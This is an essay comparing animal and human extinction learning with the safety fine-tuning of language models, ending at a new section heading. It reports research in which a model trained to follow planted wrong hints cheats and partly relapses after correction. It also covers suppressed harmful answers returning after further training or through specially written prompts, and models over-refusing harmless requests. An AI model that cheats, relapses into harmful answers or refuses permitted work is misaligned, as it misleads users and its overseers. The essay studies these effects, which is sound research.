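# Why suppressed behaviours come back: extinction learning and the safety fine-tuning of language models

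## Extinction, safety fine-tuning and how they compare

In the psychology of learning, extinction is the decline of a learned response when the signal that triggers it repeatedly appears without the event that used to follow it. Safety fine-tuning is further training that developers give a language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, after it has learned to produce text. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful behaviour. Both procedures reduce an unwanted response, but the response sometimes comes back.

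In *Robust renewal after extinction of remotely acquired Pavlovian conditioning*, Charles, Moriarty and colleagues gave rats a tone paired with a shock in a chamber with its own look, feel and smell (context A). The rats came to freeze at the tone, and freezing is a common measure of fear in rodents. For extinction, the researchers played the tone repeatedly without the shock in a different chamber (context B) over four sessions, and the freezing declined. Finally, they played the tone in both chambers. All 16 rats whose extinction had begun one day after conditioning froze more in A than in B on the first test trial, as did 14 of the 16 whose extinction had begun after 27 days.

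The language model example comes from *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first built a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to misbehave in a known way. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an openly downloadable model from OpenAI, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, most of them with a hint that pointed to a wrong option and a worked answer that followed the hint. They then measured the share of questions that the model answered correctly without a hint but switched to the hinted wrong option with one. This share was 26.1% in the original model and 70.3% after the training in cheating. Corrective training on 1,000 hinted questions with honest answers cut it to 5.9%. Training the corrected model on another 2,000 cheating examples raised the share to 35.5%, while training it instead on 6,000 reasoning examples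 unrelated to hints raised it to 11.1%.

That last rise is small, and the model still cheats less than it did originally. Refusal rates can fall further. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026), which introduces a new safety training method, also tests an older one on a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. With the older method, the refusal rate was 79.6% after safety training and 57.7% after further fine-tuning on harmless data.

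### Conditioning and extinction

The rats' fear is an instance of classical conditioning, which Ivan Pavlov studied in dogs. A neutral signal such as a tone (the conditioned stimulus, or cue) regularly precedes something that matters to the animal, such as shock or food (the unconditioned stimulus, or outcome). After some pairings, the cue alone brings on a response. The shock comes whatever the rat does. In operant conditioning, the outcome depends on the animal's action, as when a dog gets a treat for sitting at the word "sit" but nothing for barking. *A primer on operant conditioning*, by a neuroscientist who trains rats and mice, distinguishes the two by whether the outcome depends on what the animal does. Reinforcement training resembles operant conditioning in this respect, because the reward depends on what the model does.

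Extinction occurs in both forms of learning. The experimenter presents the tone without the shock or, in an operant example (Bouton, 2002), lets the rat keep pressing a lever that no longer delivers food. The response can easily return afterwards, which suggests that the animal has not unlearned the connection. Anselme and Güntürkün (2026), in *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild*, describe three kinds of relapse. In renewal, the response returns when the context changes, as in the two chambers above. In spontaneous recovery, it returns after time has passed. In reinstatement, it returns after the animal meets the outcome without the cue, for example a shock with no tone. An experimenter can also pair the cue and outcome again, and this reacquisition often takes fewer trials than the first learning did.

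Anselme and Güntürkün explain this by proposing that extinction creates a second memory and leaves the first in place. The first memory is that the tone predicts shock, and the second is that it predicts nothing. Which memory governs behaviour depends on the surroundings. The animal links what it first learns only weakly to its surroundings, but links what it learns during extinction closely to them. The fear memory therefore works almost anywhere, while the extinction memory works mainly in the place where the animal acquired it.

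Two other ways to get rid of a response are counterconditioning and punishment. In counterconditioning, the experimenter pairs the cue with an outcome of the opposite kind, such as food after a tone that used to come before a shock. In punishment, something unpleasant follows the response itself. A response can also spread to new stimuli. For example, a bird that falls ill after eating a monarch butterfly may afterwards avoid other insects too. The response typically weakens as the new stimulus becomes less like the original, and psychologists call the resulting curve a generalisation gradient.

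### How a language model learns to refuse

A language model is a network of numerical weights, often billions of them. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, developers run a huge body of text through the network and adjust the weights in small steps to reduce the sum of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This procedure has no separate score for harm, so a model that predicts chemistry texts well has learned chemistry, including the dangerous parts.

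Supervised fine-tuning applies the same calculation to different text. Each example pairs a request with the response that the developers want, and the sum should include only the response's tokens. Training on the whole transcript also teaches the model to write the user's side, and Marks, in *Sam Marks's Shortform*, calls it by far the most common mistake he sees in experimental work on alignment. For safety, developers include harmful requests paired with refusals.

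Preference training and reinforcement training work on responses that the model itself produces. In the best-known version people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to score responses the way those people would, and the score then serves as a reward. He and colleagues used a variant called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) with a simpler reward: +1 for the true option and −1 for the planted one. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, four in their experiment, and each receives an advantage

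*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *r* is its own reward and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest.

Safety fine-tuning largely produces refusals. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts a response as an explicit refusal if it contains a sentence in which the assistant says that it cannot, will not or may not do what the user asked. Counting refusals does not show whether the model could still do the harmful thing. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should treat control over capabilities as a goal of its own, describes the later stages of training as suppressing dangerous capabilities acquired in pretraining. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025), the popular methods change the weights very little and hide dangerous knowledge,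 which can then resurface through specially written prompts or by accident.

### The counterparts

That description of hidden knowledge is close to how psychologists describe extinguished fear, which is why the comparison is worth taking seriously. Going through it item by item shows that it is two comparisons.

| | Fear in a rat | First half: harmful behaviour returns | Second half: refusal spreads |
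|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | A tone | A request of the kind that used to draw the harmful behaviour | A harmful request, or words typical of one |
| Outcome | A shock | Whatever first made the behaviour likely: the text to predict, or a reward | The penalty for complying, or the reward for refusing |
| Response | Freezing | The harmful answer | A refusal |
| Role of safety training | | Extinction | Conditioning |
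| Context | The chamber | The rest of the prompt: standing instructions, format, topic, earlier conversation | The same |
| Time | Days between extinction and test | No plain counterpart; further training comes nearest | The same |
| Failure | Freezing returns in another chamber, or spreads to other sounds | Harmful answers return after more training or in a different prompt | The model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones |

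In the first half, harmful behaviour corresponds to the rat's fear, and safety training is the treatment. In the second half, refusal corresponds to the fear, and safety training instils it. *Which Words a Model Fears* belongs to the second half. Its experiments insert a single word into a prompt, or swap one word for another, and measure the change in how often a model refuses. The "fear" in the title means that change, so the comparison doesn't require the model to feel anything.

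Keeping the two halves of the comparison apart matters because some results fit either. For example, fine-tuning on harmless data lowers Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate from 79.6% to 57.7%. This is a relapse into harmful answers under the first half of the comparison and a conditioned response wearing off under the second. Which description is better depends on what the model learned first and what it learned later. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports a case in which later training masked safe behaviour. Models with extra training in reasoning had become less safe, and removing the components related to reasoning restored their safe behaviour in full. If that is right, any later training can mask any earlier learning, and harmful behaviour is no more likely to survive than other behaviour.

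### Where the comparison fails

The most serious mismatch is that safety training, as developers usually practise it, uses what conditioning researchers call counterconditioning and punishment, not extinction. Extinction removes an outcome and puts nothing in its place. He and colleagues instead gave their cheating model honest answers to copy, or rewarded the right option and penalised the planted one. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) likewise describes training in which responses that engage with a sensitive request earn a low reward or an implicit punishment.

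The formula for the advantage shows how much extinction differs from safety fine-tuning. Suppose a developer tried extinction by no longer rewarding the harmful response, so that every response in the group earned zero. Then *r* − *μ* is zero for every response, and the reward does not change the weights. (GRPO normally has a second term that holds the model near a reference copy, but that term does not depend on reward.) A rat whose lever stops delivering food eventually stops pressing, but this model would go on as before, because GRPO needs some responses in the group to score higher than others. He and colleagues found something similar with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. When they applied GRPO directly to the cheating version, the cheating rate went from 71.9% to 74.8% and the model became less accurate. When a round of supervised training came first and put some normal answers among the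 samples, GRPO reduced the rate to 1.3%. So the animal findings that apply most directly to safety training are those on counterconditioned and punished responses. Findings about plain extinction carry over only if counterconditioned and punished responses return in the same way.

Another problem with the comparison is that spontaneous recovery, which depends on the passage of time, has no plain counterpart in language models. A rat's brain changes over a few days, but the weights of a released model generally stay the same, so the same prompt and settings will produce the same spread of answers in a year as they do today. Anselme and Güntürkün mention the view that elapsed time is a kind of context. On that view, a prompt with a later date might count as a change of context, but the experimenter would have made that change, so any effect would be renewal.

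One advantage of fixed weights is that a researcher can put ten thousand prompts to a model, each in a fresh conversation, without changing it. A rat, however, learns from the tests themselves. In the experiment by Charles and colleagues, freezing in the old chamber fell after the first two test trials, and by the fourth it no longer differed between the two chambers.

It is also hard to say what corresponds to the outcome in a language model. A model picks up harmful behaviour in pretraining by learning to predict text, without any event that follows the behaviour and makes it worth repeating. Reinstatement, in which the animal meets the outcome alone, therefore has no obvious equivalent. Any experiment on reinstatement in a model would first have to define what corresponds to the shock.

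Some neuroscientists would object to comparing extinction with fine-tuning. *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (2025) agrees that animals suppress an extinguished behaviour rather than unlearn it, but lists this among the properties that are hard to reconcile with how artificial networks train and behave. Artificial networks are better known for the opposite problem, catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites an old one. The objection is reasonable but too broad, because *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) obtained faster relearning after extinction in an artificial network. Its designers built that network to model conditioning, so what a large language model does after ordinary fine-tuning has to be determined by experiment.

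Overwriting is also the main rival explanation for the results at the start of this section. If later training damages the correction, a model will drift back towards its earlier behaviour even without a second memory or competition between contexts. A relapse after more training is therefore not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

### Who has made the comparison before

Parts of this comparison have already been published, though one earlier version reverses it by treating the good behaviour as the one that is extinguished. *Alignment Fine-Tuning*, an essay by the neuroscientist who wrote the primer, offers six lessons from animal training to people who train models. One lesson concerns over-generalisation, with the butterfly as its example, and recommends training on the dangerous case and its nearest harmless neighbour side by side. Another concerns extinction, with the example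 of a puppy that learns not to jump up at people but goes back to jumping because nobody enforces the rule at home. The author at first assumed that models keep learning from their users after release, and revised the essay on hearing that they generally do not. The essay proposes experiments but does not report any.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pavlov's Dog and Large Language Models*, use conditioning to explain why a small amount of unusual text in a prompt can sway a model's answer. They acknowledge that the weights stay fixed, and their account does not involve extinction. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity* applies learned helplessness, the passivity of animals that have had no control over unpleasant events, to refusal. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) likens its method of removing data from a model to several techniques for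 weakening human memories, including extinction shortly after a reminder. The latter two papers use the psychology as an interpretation. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* presents a related idea without referring to animals. It suggests that a model that became broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples had lost its inhibitions and moved back towards the text predictor it once was.

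The most direct test is Qiao (2025), *Attention as Conditioning*. Attention is the part of a language model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. Qiao matches its components to cue, outcome and test cue, then runs the standard conditioning protocols on small trained networks. Networks with ordinary attention showed renewal: after extinction in a second context, returning to the first raised the response by 38.8% and 43.8% in the two settings. This is evidence that a network can show renewal as rats do. But the study covers associations that form within a single prompt, and Qiao explicitly excludes the slow weight changes that fine-tuning makes. Nobody appears to have run the full set of relapse protocols on a safety-trained model with the controls expected in animal research.

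### Six predictions

Supporters who take the comparison literally are committed to the following six claims. The first five are about suppressed behaviour returning, and the sixth is about refusal.

1. **Renewal in the old context.** Harmful behaviour should return when a prompt resembles the material from which the model learned it, with no further training. *Conditional misalignment* reports an effect of this form in models that look safe on standard tests.

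2. **Return in new contexts.** The behaviour should also return in prompts that resemble neither the harmful training nor the safety training, since what matters is leaving the place of extinction. In a second experiment by Charles and colleagues, 29 of 32 rats froze more in a third, neutral chamber than in the extinction chamber on the first trial. The old context can itself act as a reminder, so the effect in a model should be at least as strong there as in a new one.

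3. **Reinstatement.** A small dose of the original outcome, without the original cue, should bring the behaviour back. In a model this might be a little harmful material on an unrelated subject. If only material about the suppressed behaviour works, the model is relearning and the prediction fails.

4. **Rapid reacquisition.** A suppressed behaviour should take fewer examples to relearn than it took to learn. The figures from He and colleagues point, if anything, the other way. Two thousand examples first took GPT-OSS-20B from 26.1% to 70.3%, and after suppression another 2,000 took it only from 5.9% to 35.5%. This is a rough comparison, because a fair test would also match the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

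5. **Suppression that generalises less widely than the behaviour.** If a model learns something harmful in one setting and unlearns it in another, the harmful behaviour should carry over to fresh settings better than the correction does. The test has to give both rounds of training equally varied examples. Otherwise a narrow correction may only reflect narrow data, which anyone in machine learning would expect without hearing about rats.

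6. **Refusal that follows similarity.** The chance that a model refuses a harmless request should fall smoothly as the request becomes less like the harmful ones in its safety training. The hard part is choosing the measure of similarity beforehand. Two requests can share most of their words and differ completely in what they ask for, and a gradient along the words would mean something quite different from a gradient along the meaning.

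## How extinguished responses return in animals

Ivan Pavlov found the first form of relapse in dogs that had learned to salivate at the sound of a metronome. As Anselme and Güntürkün recount, he trained them by following the metronome with meat powder. When he then played the metronome without giving food, the dogs eventually stopped salivating. After a break of minutes to hours, the metronome made them salivate again. Pavlov concluded that extinction had inhibited the response without making the dogs forget what they had learned, and that this inhibition was less stable than the original learning.

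Later experiments followed this spontaneous recovery over days. Quirk (2002), in *Memory for Extinction of Conditioned Fear Is Long-lasting*, gave rats seven pairings of a tone with a shock and, an hour later, 20 tones without a shock. He then tested them after a delay of 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 10 or 14 days. Freezing rose gradually with the delay and had fully returned by day 10. Quirk also tested rats that had the pairings but no extinction, and found that fear strengthening by itself over time did not account for the rise. The recovered fear extinguished faster the second time, so the rats must have kept some memory of extinction even after freezing had fully returned.

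*Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions* reports a similar experiment with a day between conditioning and extinction. The rats were tested the next day and again 7, 14, 21 or 28 days later, and extinction again suppressed the fear only temporarily. Anselme and Güntürkün also cite rats whose responses still recovered after more than a hundred attempts at extinction, although the recoveries get weaker with repetition.

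It is less clear what the delay changes in the animal. Robert Rescorla reviewed the evidence in *Spontaneous Recovery* (2004), found it "relatively sparse and quite mixed", and suspected several causes. Language models lack a counterpart to the delay, and as long as psychologists disagree about how it affects animals, nobody can say what would have to change in a model to imitate its effect.

### Renewal in three forms

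Psychologists label a renewal experiment with three letters, for the contexts of first learning, extinction and testing. Mark Bouton and Robert Bolles reported ABA renewal of fear in rats in 1979, and Charles and colleagues used the same design, with their tone and two chambers.

ABA renewal could occur simply because the rat fears chamber A itself, or feels safe in chamber B whatever it hears there. To address these possibilities, Charles and colleagues also put the rats in chamber A with no tone and no shock on each day of extinction. After the renewal tests, they paired a new sound, a click, with shock in a third chamber and then played it in A and B. The rats froze at the click equally in both, so chamber B signalled only that the extinguished tone would bring no shock, not that the chamber was safe in general. Psychologists call a context with this role a negative occasion setter.

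ABA renewal could occur because chamber A reminds the rat of the shocks or simply because the rat has left chamber B, where extinction took place. An ABC experiment distinguishes between these explanations because the animal has never experienced the outcome in chamber C, so nothing there can remind it of the outcome. Charles and colleagues used a neutral third chamber and found renewal about as strong as in their ABA experiment, so leaving the extinction context is enough to cause renewal. The same result in a language model would be harder for developers to deal with than a known trigger, because they could not list the risky prompts in advance.

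In the AAB form, the animal learns and extinguishes the response in one place and is then tested somewhere new. Anselme and Güntürkün cite rats whose freezing returned this way. The effect is unreliable when the outcome is a reward. *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* (Khoo, Sciascia and colleagues, 2020) tested all three forms in 69 rats. One sound came with a little alcohol or sugar water, and a control sound came with nothing. The researchers counted how often each rat entered the fluid port during each sound. After 19 sessions of training and 12 of extinction, they compared each rat's responding in the renewal and extinction contexts. They also listed 16 earlier studies of learning with food or drug rewards.

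| Form | Learning | Extinction | Test | Earlier studies that found renewal | Rats in Khoo and colleagues' experiments that responded more in the renewal context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | A | B | A | 15 of 15 | 19 of 23 |
| ABC | A | B | C | 8 of 9; the other found it with sugar but not alcohol | 15 of 23 |
| AAB | A | A | B | 5 of 11 | 6 of 23 |

Khoo and colleagues estimated that ABC renewal was three to four times smaller than ABA renewal, and the ABC effect narrowly missed statistical significance. In the AAB experiment, rats trained with alcohol responded less in the new context than in the old one, which is the opposite of renewal. Rodríguez-Lausell, Goold and colleagues (2026), in *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse*, also conclude that ABA designs produce more renewal of alcohol seeking than ABC or AAB designs. Charles and colleagues found nearly equal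 ABA and ABC renewal, but they studied fear and tested the two designs in separate experiments, so their results are an exception to the usual ranking but don't overturn it.

It is unclear why AAB renewal is weak. Khoo and colleagues suggest that an animal in this design unlearns its expectations of both the place and the sound, and that the resulting inhibition is strong enough to carry over to the new context. Very long extinction can abolish AAB renewal of fear while leaving ABA renewal intact. The difference between the designs matters for how developers correct a model. The cheating model of He and colleagues learned to cheat, and then learned to stop, on the same kind of hinted question. This is closest to the AAB design, so the animal evidence suggests that a change of prompt would cause less relapse in this model than in one that learned its bad behaviour in one format and lost it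 in another.

Todd, Winterbauer and Bouton, in *Effects of the amount of acquisition and contextual generalization*, found that the amount of initial training also influences how much a rewarded response renews, and that initial training in several contexts strengthens ABC renewal. Pretraining presents a model with dangerous material in far more contexts than safety training covers. If the comparison holds, harmful answers learned in pretraining should be especially prone to return in new contexts.

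Renewal can restore the form of a behaviour along with its frequency. In *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, rats had a row of levers, and only the middle one produced rewards. They pressed that lever most and its neighbours next most. During extinction their presses spread more widely across the row, and a return to the original context briefly brought back the old pattern. In a second experiment, where any lever could produce rewards, each rat developed its own pattern, and the match between that pattern and the renewed one was moderate at best.

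### Reinstatement and resurgence

In 1975 Rescorla and Heth reported that shocks alone could reverse much of the effect of extinction. Rescorla and Cunningham (1977), in *The erasure of reinstated fear*, replicated the finding. Their rats pressed a bar for food, and the researchers measured fear by how far a tone interrupted the pressing. The score was

*A* / (*A* + *B*)

where *A* is the rate of pressing during the tone and *B* the rate just before it. A rat that ignores the tone scores 0.5 and a rat that stops pressing scores 0. In one group the average had risen to 0.44 by the end of extinction. The rats then received four shocks with no tone, and at the first tone of the next session the score was 0.18. At the second tone it was already 0.34, so the fear faded fast. This experiment had no group that went without the extra shocks, and Rescorla and Cunningham relied on earlier studies in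 which the fear did not return without them. The shocks did not make rats afraid of a light that had never come before a shock, which counts against a general rise in fearfulness.

Rescorla and Heth proposed that extinction weakens the animal's memory of the shock as well as the link between tone and shock, and that reinstatement occurs because a fresh shock restores this memory. Rescorla and Cunningham supported this by showing some rats a light they already feared, without a shock, after the extra shocks and before the tone. This light removed much of the reinstated fear, while a neutral light did not.

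Bouton's explanation gives context a larger role. The animal learns to expect shocks in the place where the new ones happen, and so reacts to the tone again there. *Reinstatement of fear to an extinguished conditioned stimulus* (2002) supports a role for context, but a more complicated one. Rats froze at the tone again when they were tested outside the extinction context, whether the new shocks had come inside or outside it. An experiment on reinstatement in a language model should therefore vary the format of the harmful material as well as its subject. A researcher who presented the material in one format and tested only in another might miss an effect that depends on the two matching.

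Resurgence involves two responses. A rat first gets food by pressing one lever. The experimenter then stops rewarding that response and rewards another, and the rat switches. When the second response stops producing food too, the rat goes back to the first. *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery* (Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik, 2026) uses a broader definition, in which the conditions for the second response only have to get worse. Anselme and Güntürkün compare resurgence to ABC renewal, with the rewarded replacement as part of the extinction context. Extinction also makes animals try many different responses, so a good experiment includes a lever that never produced food. Without it, a return to the old lever may just reflect this general increase in activity.

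In a safety-trained model, the replacement response is refusal. If developers later penalise refusals because the model turns down too many harmless requests, resurgence would predict a return of harmful answers. That return alone would be poor evidence for the comparison, because a model's probabilities add up to one, so making refusal less likely always makes something else more likely. A better test would include an equivalent of the lever that was never rewarded, which would be some other unwanted response that the model had never learned to favour. Resurgence predicts that the probability of the old harmful answers will rise more than the probability of that response.

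### Fast and slow relearning

Rodríguez-Lausell and colleagues describe relearning as typically faster than first learning, and the experiments they review on alcohol suggest that extinction does little to prevent it. When pressing earned alcohol again, rats that had been through extinction pressed less at the start of a session than rats that had not, but the two groups' totals were comparable. The researchers also raised the number of presses required for each drink until the rats gave up. The rats that had been through extinction gave up sooner than the others but later than they had during their first training. In another experiment, a cue that reminded rats of extinction reduced renewal but did not reduce relearning.

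Relearning is not always fast. In 1986 Bouton reported that rats relearned a fear slowly after long extinction. This is consistent with his account. If the animal relearns in the extinction context, that context keeps bringing back the memory that the tone is harmless, which competes with the old fear. Rapid relearning is more likely when the new pairings remind the animal of its first training.

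This weakens the prediction of rapid reacquisition in models. A theory that allows both fast and slow relearning predicts neither, which is a problem for the comparison if its supporters cite Bouton's slow rats to explain why He and colleagues' model did not relearn cheating any faster. A more useful prediction is that a model should relearn faster when the new harmful examples come in a format unlike that of the corrective training, given the same number of examples and the same training settings. *Behavioral and immunohistochemical characterization of rapid reconditioning following extinction of contextual fear* notes that relearning has an advantage over other tests of relapse because it allows a direct comparison of the same training trial before and after extinction. Researchers can make the same comparison in fine-tuning experiments by using identical examples before and after corrective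 training.

### Behaviour suppressed by punishment

Most of these experiments suppressed a response by withholding the outcome, whereas safety training often penalises the response. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* (Marchant, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments closer to that practice. Rats learned to press a lever for alcohol in context A. In context B the lever still delivered alcohol, but some presses also brought a shock, and the rats largely stopped pressing. They pressed again when tested in context A without alcohol. The same happened with cocaine. Bouton and Schepers (2015) found the same effect with food, and also found that punished pressing returned in a third context, where the rats had been neither rewarded nor punished.

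The punished rats stopped pressing in context B because pressing caused the shock, and not simply out of fear, which had made rats freeze at the tone. Researchers showed this by giving other rats the same number of shocks at the same times, regardless of what those rats did. These rats kept working for food or cocaine.

These results answer part of the objection that safety training is not extinction. A behaviour that a penalty has completely suppressed in one context can still return in another. Punishment and extinction still teach different things, since the reward stays available during punishment. Marchant and colleagues leave open whether renewal works in the same way after both. Safety training also differs from punishment in rats. A punished rat can always do nothing, whereas a language model has to produce some response, so a penalty on one response moves probability to the others.

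### New learning or unlearning

Like Anselme and Güntürkün, Bouton concludes from such results that extinction is new learning and that it depends on its context more than the first learning does. The evidence for this difference is that a change of context before extinction usually has little effect on the response, while a change after extinction brings it back. Before extinction, as Charles and colleagues note, rats often respond as strongly to a cue in a new chamber as in the one where they learned about it. Time shows the same asymmetry, if elapsed time counts as context. Rats that waited 27 days between conditioning and extinction froze about as much during extinction as rats that waited one day, but in Quirk's experiment the fear had returned ten days after extinction.

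The first learning does depend partly on context, though. At the start of extinction, Khoo and colleagues' rats responded more to the sound in the context where they had learned about it than in another one. Khoo and colleagues suggest that the rats had come to associate the context itself with a drink. This result is still consistent with the first learning generalising better than extinction does.

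Other researchers have argued that extinction can erase part of the original learning. Myers, Ressler and Davis, in *Different mechanisms of fear extinction dependent on length of time*, varied the interval between conditioning and extinction. Rats that began extinction 24 to 72 hours after learning showed moderate to strong renewal, reinstatement and spontaneous recovery, while those that began after ten minutes to an hour showed little or none. Barad (2006), in *Is extinction of fear erasure or inhibition?*, took this as evidence that extinction erases fear soon after learning and inhibits it later. He linked the early erasure to a process in the brain that can reverse a newly strengthened connection between cells only within about an hour.

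That conclusion has not held up well in its original form. Quirk's rats began extinction after one hour, and their fear came back completely. Charles and colleagues report that researchers now generally accept the opposite, that extinction minutes after learning lasts less well than extinction a day later. In one experiment they cite (Woods and Bouton, 2008), fear fell faster when extinction began after ten minutes than after 24 hours, but more of it recovered afterwards. These results give little support to the hope that developers could erase a harmful behaviour in a language model by correcting it as soon as it appears.

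Extinction may still erase some of the original learning. Relapse shows that part of it survived, but measuring how much requires a comparison with animals that had no extinction. Goode and Maren (2018), in *Common neurocircuitry mediating drug and fear relapse in preclinical models*, say that fear often returns to the level seen in such animals, which suggests that little was erased in those cases. Where fear returns only partially, the animal may have lost some of the original learning, or the test context may have resembled the extinction context enough to maintain some inhibition. Behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations. The distinction matters in practice for language models, because a change of prompt could bring back only what training had left in the weights.

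### Relapse as a second try

Bouton's account describes how relapse happens but not why animals would have evolved to relapse. Anselme and Güntürkün argue that relapse looks like a fault only in a laboratory cage with one lever and no more food. In the wild, an animal whose usual behaviour stops being rewarded does well to try harder, come back later or try something else. Erasing the old behaviour would be a mistake, because it may become useful again. Flowers refill with nectar, and hummingbirds and bumblebees time their return visits accordingly, which resembles spontaneous recovery. An animal that has given up on an area and then finds a single item of food starts searching again, as in reinstatement. Trinidad guppies that fled from an artificial bird of prey returned to the surface once it had gone, which is roughly ABA renewal.

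The argument rests mostly on resemblances of this kind, and some are loose. Anselme and Güntürkün concede that the evidence for ABA renewal in nature is unclear, since the colour of a chamber wall does not matter to a rat the way a predator overhead matters to a guppy. They predict that species that feed on nectar will show strong spontaneous recovery or renewal, that desert animals that search for windblown seeds will show weaker forms, and that giving animals something else to do will reduce relapse. The account would fail if species with different ways of life relapsed alike, or if alternatives made no difference, but the comparison between species is still only a proposal.

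Little of this carries over to a trained model. Natural selection did not shape it, it has no food to find, and a released model with fixed weights does not learn from a failed attempt, so the animal's motive to try again has no counterpart. But even when survival is not at stake, a learner does better to keep a rule that holds in some settings and learn the exceptions than to delete it. Much pretraining text follows such rules, since the right next word depends on the kind of document. Training on it may therefore make a model more likely to learn a correction as one more exception, though this is a conjecture that fine-tuning experiments would have to test.

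Some evidence suggests that renewal does not need an evolutionary history. Anselme and Güntürkün describe an artificial neural network that controlled a simulated animal and showed ABA renewal, although it was neither programmed to do so nor given an explicit signal that the context had changed. Renewal occurred only when the network used experience replay, in which it continued training on stored records of earlier experience. Safety fine-tuning on new examples alone includes no replay, so this result gives no reason to expect renewal from it.

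## Relapse and spreading fear in people

Clinicians use extinction in exposure therapy, which Anselme and Güntürkün call the gold standard for treating phobias and other forms of anxiety. Between 10% and 14% of adults in Europe have an anxiety disorder in any given year. According to *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy*, the therapist and the patient first rank the feared situations by how much fear they cause. For someone with social anxiety, meeting two or three friends might rank near the bottom and giving a public talk near the top. The patient then faces such situations repeatedly, in reality, in imagination or in virtual reality, and finds that the expected harm does not happen. Someone who fears a physical sensation may bring it on deliberately.

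The patient also has to manage without an escape route or a protective ritual. *Rethinking Extinction* (Dunsmoor, Niv and colleagues, 2015) explains that if an action seems to prevent the feared outcome during extinction, the learner credits the action and keeps treating the cue as dangerous. The fear then returns once the action is no longer possible. For example, a patient who always carries tranquillisers in crowded shops may learn only that shops are bearable with tranquillisers.

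Exposure is often one part of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which also teaches patients to deal with anxious thoughts and bodily symptoms. Many published relapse figures cover CBT as a whole, so they are only a rough measure of how well extinction lasts.

### How often fear returns

Anselme and Güntürkün report that about 19–62% of patients who at first benefit from exposure therapy relapse. (One of the four works they cite for this is about foraging bumblebees, presumably because of a numbering error.) *Heart Rate Variability Predicts Therapy Outcome in Anxiety Disorders* (Fagioli, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025) gives the same range and cites several older clinical sources, but describes it as the share of patients with "some degree" of returning fear, which is a much weaker claim than relapse. *Relapse of successfully treated anxiety and fear* (Boschen, Neumann and Waters, 2009)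 gives a range of 33–50% and adds that the returning fear is usually weaker than the fear before treatment.

Suppose a patient's fear of spiders falls from 80 to 20 on a hundred-point scale during therapy and is at 35 a year later. Some fear has returned, but the patient is still much less afraid than before therapy and might not qualify for a diagnosis. Studies that count such patients as relapsed will report higher relapse rates than studies that don't.

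Two reviews that pooled studies of relapse after CBT found lower rates. Levy, O'Bryan and Tolin (2021) found an overall rate of 14%, with no significant difference between disorders. Their 17 studies had only 337 patients in total, about 20 each. The rate was lower in studies that defined relapse as meeting the criteria for a diagnosis again. Lorimer, Kellett and colleagues (2020), in *Predictors of relapse and recurrence following cognitive behavioural therapy for anxiety-related disorders*, found an average of 23.8% across nine studies. *Recurrence of anxiety disorders and its predictors in the general population* describes a cohort study that followed patients for 12 years and found a higher range.

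| Source | What counts as a return | Patients | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fagioli and colleagues | Some degree of returning fear | Successfully treated patients in older studies | 19–62% |
| Boschen and colleagues | Relapse or returning fear | Successfully treated patients in older studies | 33–50% |
| *Recurrence of anxiety disorders and its predictors in the general population* | The disorder again, within 12 years | Those who recovered, out of 711 people from treatment centres | 39–58%, depending on the disorder |
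| Lorimer and colleagues | Each study's own definition | 532 in nine studies of CBT | 13–42%, average 23.8% |
| Levy and colleagues | Each study's own definition | 337 in 17 studies of CBT | 14% |

Lorimer and colleagues show how much definitions of relapse vary. Five of their nine studies rated how ill the patient was on a seven-point scale, and a patient had to score above 2 ("borderline ill") to count as relapsed. Most of these added further conditions. Three other studies required the full diagnosis to return. The last counted patients as relapsed if they had worsened by more than measurement error could explain.

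The studies also followed patients for between one and 14 years. Longer follow-up should produce higher rates because patients have more time to relapse. Yet the three studies that required a full diagnosis had median follow-ups of four, six and eight years, and their rates were among the five lowest. Additional treatment does not explain these low rates, because no patient in the three studies had further therapy during follow-up. The strict definition of relapse is a likely reason, though the same research group ran all three studies, and two of them shared patients. The disorder may also matter, since the highest rates were for obsessive-compulsive disorder, with 35% relapsing within one year and 42% within two.

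The relapse rate also depends on which patients are counted. Only a patient who has recovered can relapse, and *Remission in CBT for adult anxiety disorders* (2018) found an average recovery rate of 51.0% across 100 articles, which again varied with the definition. A relapse rate of 14% therefore leaves out roughly half of the people who had the therapy. A strict definition of recovery probably lowers the relapse rate, since the patients who meet it must worsen more before they count as relapsed.

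Many trials don't report relapse. Lorimer and colleagues cite a review of 69 trials of CBT, only six of which gave relapse rates. Most compared average symptoms at follow-up, and an average can stay level while some patients keep improving and others relapse.

Researchers who study language models must also choose what counts as a relapse. In an experiment by He and colleagues, the corrected model cheated somewhat more after training on unrelated reasoning examples, but still less than the original model. This is a relapse if any increase counts, but not if the model has to cheat as often as the original did. Researchers should choose the threshold for saying that suppressed behaviour "comes back" before they see the results.

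### From the laboratory to the clinic

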